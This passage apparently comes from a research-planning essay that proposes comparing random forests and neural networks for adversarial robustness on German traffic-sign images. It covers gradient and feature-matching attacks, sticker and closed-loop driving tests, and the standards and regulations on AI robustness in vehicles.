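GTSRB would suit a direct comparison, since researchers have already trained both forests and networks on it. The experiment needs at least four models, because a forest can differ from a network in both its input and its method of classification. Every model would start from the same 40-by-40-pixel colour image (4,800 values). The main budget could be an L-infinity change of 8/255, which would allow a rough comparison with the certified trees for pairs of German signs.

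| Arm | Input to the final classifier | Main attacks | Possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | Features learned by its own earlier layers | AutoAttack, plus an adaptive attack | Layer-by-layer bounds, probably loose |
| Pixel forest | 4,800 pixel values | Exact program, leaf-tuple search | Exact program |
| HOG forest | 1,568 edge features | Gradient approximation and query attacks, through the extractor | Probably none that is useful |
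| Network-feature forest | The same learned features as the pixel network | Gradient approximation, feature matching and query attacks, through the network's layers | Layer-by-layer bounds combined with a forest verifier, probably loose |

The exact program took 375 seconds per image for boosted trees on handwritten digits. At that rate, running it on the pixel forest for 400 signs would take about 42 hours. It could take much longer, since the sign images have six times as many values as the digits and GTSRB has 43 classes. A researcher could start with two classes, or set a time limit and report the bounds that the solver returns.

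The HOG forest is the hardest to attack well. One possible adaptive attack has five steps:

1. Train a small network to reproduce the forest's class scores from the HOG features.
2. Replace the parts of the HOG calculation that jump, such as assigning each edge to a single direction bin, with smooth versions.
3. Use the gradient through both replacements to change the pixels, keeping every change within the budget.
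4. Run the altered image through the real extractor and the real forest, and count a success only if the real forest is wrong.
5. If it is still right, continue from the most promising image with attacks that query the real system.

An attacker can also use feature matching. The exact program can find a feature vector z′ that fools the forest, and the attacker then searches within the budget for an image x′ that minimises ‖φ(x′) − z′‖, where φ is the feature extractor. An approximate match is enough if φ(x′) falls in the same leaves as z′.

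Each pair of arms answers a different question:

- **Pixel network and network-feature forest:** these have the same earlier layers, so the difference comes from the final classifier. For a clean comparison, the researcher should freeze those layers and train the network's last layer and the forest on the same images.
- **Pixel forest and HOG forest:** the classifier is the same type, so the difference comes from using edge features instead of pixels.
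- **HOG forest and network-feature forest:** this compares hand-made features with learned ones.
- **Pixel network and pixel forest:** this compares two complete methods that both start from pixels. A difference could come from the features that the network learns, from the classifier or from both.

Adding a fifth arm, a small network trained on HOG features, would let the researcher compare a forest with a network on two sets of features. If the forest did better than the network on learned features but worse on HOG features, no general claim about forests would hold even for this dataset.

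Four arms make six pairs, and testing each at the usual 5% level makes a false finding more likely, so the researcher should name the main comparison in advance. To measure the effect of trees themselves, the best choice is to compare the pixel network with the network-feature forest. Each of five training runs could provide both models, which would make the comparison paired across runs as well as images.

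### Printed signs and whole vehicles

A model that does well against faint pixel changes may do badly against stickers, so the second stage should use printed signs. The researcher would design a separate sticker for each arm, using the same area, printable colours and range of viewing conditions. Every arm should then classify signs bearing each of the stickers, to show how well each model resists its own attack and how well attacks transfer. The test should also include unaltered printed signs and signs with random-pattern stickers, since printing and poor light can cause errors without an attack.

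A fair comparison measures how often each model classifies the sign correctly, not how often it outputs the attacker's chosen label. The number of independent passes matters more than the number of video frames, because a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 300 images of one sign in one kind of light.

The third stage would put each model into the same driving system, with the same detector, tracking software, planner and brakes. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, notes that static benchmarks rarely capture how an attack affects the whole system. The test should therefore be closed-loop, count missed stops, unnecessary braking and collisions, and record how long each model takes per image. A simulator can provide many runs, and a smaller number on a closed track can show whether the simulation is realistic.

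If a car completes 100 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

### What standards and regulations ask for

Four official documents are relevant to robustness in road vehicles, but none prescribes a test like this one. The most specific to AI in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for the document to set detailed requirements. Manufacturers instead have to argue, with evidence, that the AI in a particular system is acceptably safe. The document has chapters on testing and on choosing metrics, and covers machine learning in general without detailing specific methods. Since 10 February 2026, ISO has listed it as a standard to be revised.

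UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to manage security risks and test their protective measures before a type of vehicle can be approved. In 2023, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues wrote in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* that neither this regulation nor ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, considered the particular problems of AI. The team, which included staff from Germany's federal office for information security and the car-parts maker ZF, proposed 50 requirements to fill the gap, one of which is that a system must stay within an allowed worst-case error, including under adversarial attack. They tried out three of the requirements on a neural network for recognising traffic signs.

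Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which it calls adversarial examples. It doesn't specify a norm, a budget or an attack. The requirement doesn't apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, but the Act requires the European Commission to take it into account when writing future rules under that law.

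NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), is a guide to concepts and terms, not a set of requirements. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues intend it to inform other standards and future guides to good practice. OECD's catalogue entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), updated in May 2026, still listed the March 2025 edition.

More technical standards are closer to a test protocol. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods for proving that small input changes can't alter the label a neural network assigns. A draft third part covers statistical measures of robustness. The 2023 standard is about neural networks, so a manufacturer that used a forest would have to justify its own choice of verification method.
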